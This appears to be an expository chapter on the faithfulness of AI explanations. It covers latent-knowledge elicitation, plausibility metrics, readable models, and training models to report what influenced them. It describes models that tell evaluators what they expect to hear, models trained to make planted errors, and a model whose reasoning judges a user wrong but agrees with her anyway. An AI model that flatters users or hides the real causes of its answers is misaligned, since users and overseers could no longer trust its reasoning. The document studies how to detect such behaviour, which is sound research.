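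Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. Their human simulator instead gives the evaluator's best guess. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally is a human simulator. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, training may still produce a human simulator.

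The second theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how likely failure is. It also assumes that the training method does not favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others. Real methods may favour some, for instance because they are simpler, and developers can examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables. That assumption makes honesty easier to define, so dropping it would probably make the problem harder.

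Researchers have also tried to recover knowledge from models they trained to give wrong answers. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes experiments by Mallen and colleagues with "quirky" models, which made systematic errors when, for example, the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' middle layers could often still recover the right answer. This is encouraging, but the researchers had installed the errors themselves and knew the right answers, whereas nobody knows them for the hidden tampering in the vault.

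*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a different remedy, in which developers vary the quality of the evaluator during training and tell the model how good each evaluator is. This gives the model an incentive to distinguish the truth from what a weak evaluator would accept. After deployment, developers ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. But training never includes an ideal evaluator, so they are again relying on the model to extend the pattern as they hope.

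Capable models seem to report their beliefs consistently. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred what a model believed about a case from many of its responses, then tried to predict its other outputs from a single stated probability. For the best models, that probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inference. An operator could therefore learn a good deal by asking the model. But a model that consistently imitated human beliefs might also do well on this test, because its stated probability and its other responses would agree.

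### Plausibility as a target

Developers of other explanation methods can reward plausibility too, by selecting the method whose output looks most like a person's explanation. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of 181 papers that proposed explanation methods and evaluated them quantitatively. Of these papers, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common of the twelve measures the reviewers counted. Researchers usually score it by how much a method's highlights overlap with the words or image regions that people marked as important.

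The paper's main objection is that this treats explanation like prediction. A doctor's label is a sensible target for a model that has to recognise tumours, but a doctor's reasons are not the correct explanation of how the model reached its verdict. If a classifier relies on the markers at the edge of an X-ray, the map that explains its verdict should highlight those markers, even though this would lower the map's plausibility score. Developers might raise the score by changing the classifier to rely on the lungs, but that would improve the classifier, not the method that explains it.

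A method can also score higher on average plausibility but be worse at helping users tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. Method A gives plausible explanations for 95% of the model's answers, right or wrong. Method B gives them for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Average plausibility is 95% for A and 68% for B. But if users accept an answer only when its explanation is plausible, 80% of the answers they accept will be right with method A, and 94% with method B. The paper therefore recommends making plausibility track whether the decision was good, rather than maximising it for its own sake.

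Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give the best reason not to dismiss plausibility. They argue that people can learn what a model does from an explanation derived from it, but also need their own intuitions about the task to tell when the model is wrong. For example, a radiologist shown an explanation that highlights the edge of an X-ray can recognise a fault only because they know that disease doesn't show up there. In the experiments, participants were more likely to agree with a prediction when the researchers had removed participants' intuitions about the task, and also when the explanation matched those intuitions.

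Readers therefore need to judge whether an explanation is plausible, which is a reason for developers not to optimise explanations for plausibility. When a faulty decision tends to produce an odd explanation, a reader's surprise can help them notice the fault. If a method makes every explanation look sensible, readers lose that warning even though the decision is still faulty.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would judge explanations by whether they help people act well. They suggest, for instance, that a language model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check those arguments without knowing how the model produced them. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That claim seems too strong for the doctor's case, though it is right for an engineer who wants to repair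 the model, or for anyone deciding how much authority to give it.

### Models simple enough to read

Developers could avoid the risk of an explanation misdescribing a model by using a model that needs no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). One of her examples is a short list of rules that uses only a defendant's age, sex and number of previous offences to predict whether they will be arrested again. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system whose formula is secret.

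With such a list, the explanation and the computation are the same thing. Defendants can check their own details, and critics can see that the rules use sex and argue about whether they should. The data-centre agent's decision is even simpler because it depends on one flag. Its developers could make that decision with one line of ordinary code and use a language model only to report which condition the code had met.

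This works best for tables of meaningful facts. Nobody has a short list of rules that can write software or hold a conversation as well as a large language model. A readable model can also learn a misleading pattern. Some models that developers call interpretable are less readable than they look, such as the text classifiers whose highlighting could hide a verdict. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* warns that developers must validate the explanations of these models too.

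### Training models on measured causes

Developers who want to keep a complex model can try rewarding it for explanations that match the results of experiments on it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with Qwen3-8B. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether and how its answer changed. They trained a copy of the model to predict these results. In another task, the copy had to predict the effect of replacing some of the original's activations while it completed a factual sentence. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole result right.

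| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Removing the hint changed the untrained model's answer in about half the cases, but the model rarely predicted that it would. Training corrected most of these errors. The resulting explanations are also easy to understand, since a sentence like "without the hint, the answer would have been C" gives the predicted result of a counterfactual test.

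Li and colleagues think the copy did better than Llama because a model has "privileged access" to its own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) replies that a model naturally works with its own kind of activations, while another model has to learn to translate them, so the advantage need not involve anything like introspection. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgements about language in which similarity between models largely explained the same kind of advantage. This view fits one of Li's own results, in which Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, described that model's internal features as well as a copy of the model did. Self-explanations do have a small advantage in ordinary use. In Mayne's tests, they scored between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The survey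 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

An operator doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the accuracy of the explanation matters more than its source. A more practical limit is that Li's trained copy explains the original model, and training may have changed the copy. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) partly eases this concern by reporting that, as training changed a model's behaviour, its explanations described the new behaviour better than they described the fixed examples it was learning from. Li and colleagues still advise checking such explanations by experiment when the stakes are high.

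A model may also learn what influenced it but fail to mention this when asked to explain itself. Cheah and colleagues inserted words into questions and recorded whether the answer changed. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. If Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model might instead say that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the added word changed the answer, and leave it out otherwise.

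Cheah and colleagues first trained two small models to say yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed the answer. The models became fairly good at this, with a correlation of up to about 0.66 between their replies and the truth, but their ordinary explanations still left out words that had mattered. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned the word if and only if it had changed the answer. The correlation between mentioning a word and being influenced by it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a kind of question the models had not seen in training.

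If a word matters in half of the cases and errors are evenly split, a correlation of 0.66 means that the explanation is right about the word 83% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the explanation is still wrong about one time in six. The cases used for the reward also need to be balanced, because if a word mattered in only one case in 20, a model that never mentioned it would still get 95% of the reward.

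The skill transferred poorly to other influences. After training on inserted words, Llama became somewhat better at admitting the influence of a user's opinion, but Qwen did not. Neither model became better at admitting the influence of inserted words after training on user opinions. Training a model to admit one kind of influence therefore gives little assurance that it will admit another.

### Rewarding explanations that predict

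A broader reward would favour any explanation that helps a reader predict what the model will do. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had a second language model read a model's reasoning and predict that model's answer to a changed question. Their main experiments changed the question by removing a cue, such as the user's opinion. When the prediction was wrong, the original model rewrote its reasoning to acknowledge the cue, and they trained it on versions that led to correct predictions.

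On problems about whether one statement follows from another, the reader could identify 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Just asking a model to reason faithfully worked much less well. The rewritten reasoning averaged about 133 words, compared with 137 before, so the models became more correct without becoming less concise.

In one of their examples, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks not. Before training, the model reasoned that this was a minor matter and agreed with her. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and agreed with her anyway. Training made the explanation correct but did not improve the decision. The woman would probably prefer the earlier reasoning,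 but the later reasoning is more useful to a developer who wants to stop the model flattering people.

The gains were much smaller when the changed question did not involve a planted cue. Predictions improved by about two percentage points, and on two of the four sets of questions this was because the model's answers had become more consistent, not because its reasoning had become more informative. Training also did little for cues that argue against an option. Their score, which combines detection and false alarms, rose from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an option rose from 34% to 72%. Training on one kind of question, with or without planted cues, did not help with the other kind. The method has so far achieved least with causes that nobody planted, which are the kind that everyday explanations mostly concern.

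Mayne and colleagues suggest using their prediction score as a reward. The score varies a lot by subject. On average, explanations achieved 43% of the possible improvement in prediction for questions about diabetes, but only 6% for moral dilemmas about driverless cars. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The principle was a respectable reason, but it led every observer model to predict the swapped case incorrectly.

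Developers would have to choose the test cases carefully. On the data-centre log, the temperature story gives 88% of the possible improvement in prediction, so a reward based on the log would teach the agent to keep giving it. The choice of reader also matters, because a language model might learn a good deal from reasoning that an operator would find unreadable. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore had both people and models make the predictions, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive. A reward based on people's predictions would come closer to meeting both standards, though those predictions would be slower and more expensive to collect.

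### Matching what readers take from an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation must describe the causes correctly, and that the model must also behave as readers will infer from the explanation. They call this "aligned faithfulness". A correct list of highlighted words fails this standard if readers assume that the words' meaning decided the verdict when the pattern of highlighting decided it.

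Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy, which they call predict-select-verify, has the model first reach a verdict from the whole text. A selector then picks words as evidence for that verdict, and the model reads those words alone to check that they lead to the same verdict. Readers can now correctly take the highlights as evidence for a decision the model had already made. The selector also cannot lower the model's accuracy, because the verdict comes first. Jacovi and Goldberg also choose words that favour the verdict over a particular alternative, since people usually want to know why the model chose one over the other.

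The check would reject the data-centre agent's explanation, because the agent leaves the rack running when it is given only the rising temperature and no alert. But the check can still pass a false reason, because it tests only whether the chosen words are enough to produce the verdict, not whether the verdict depended on them. A classifier given only the word "disappointed" from the review of the film about Iran might well return a negative verdict, even though its verdict on the full review depended on "Iran".

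Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated the new design with examples but did not measure what readers concluded from it. Researchers could test the design by showing people the highlights, asking them what the classifier would do if one word changed, and then changing the word to check their answers.
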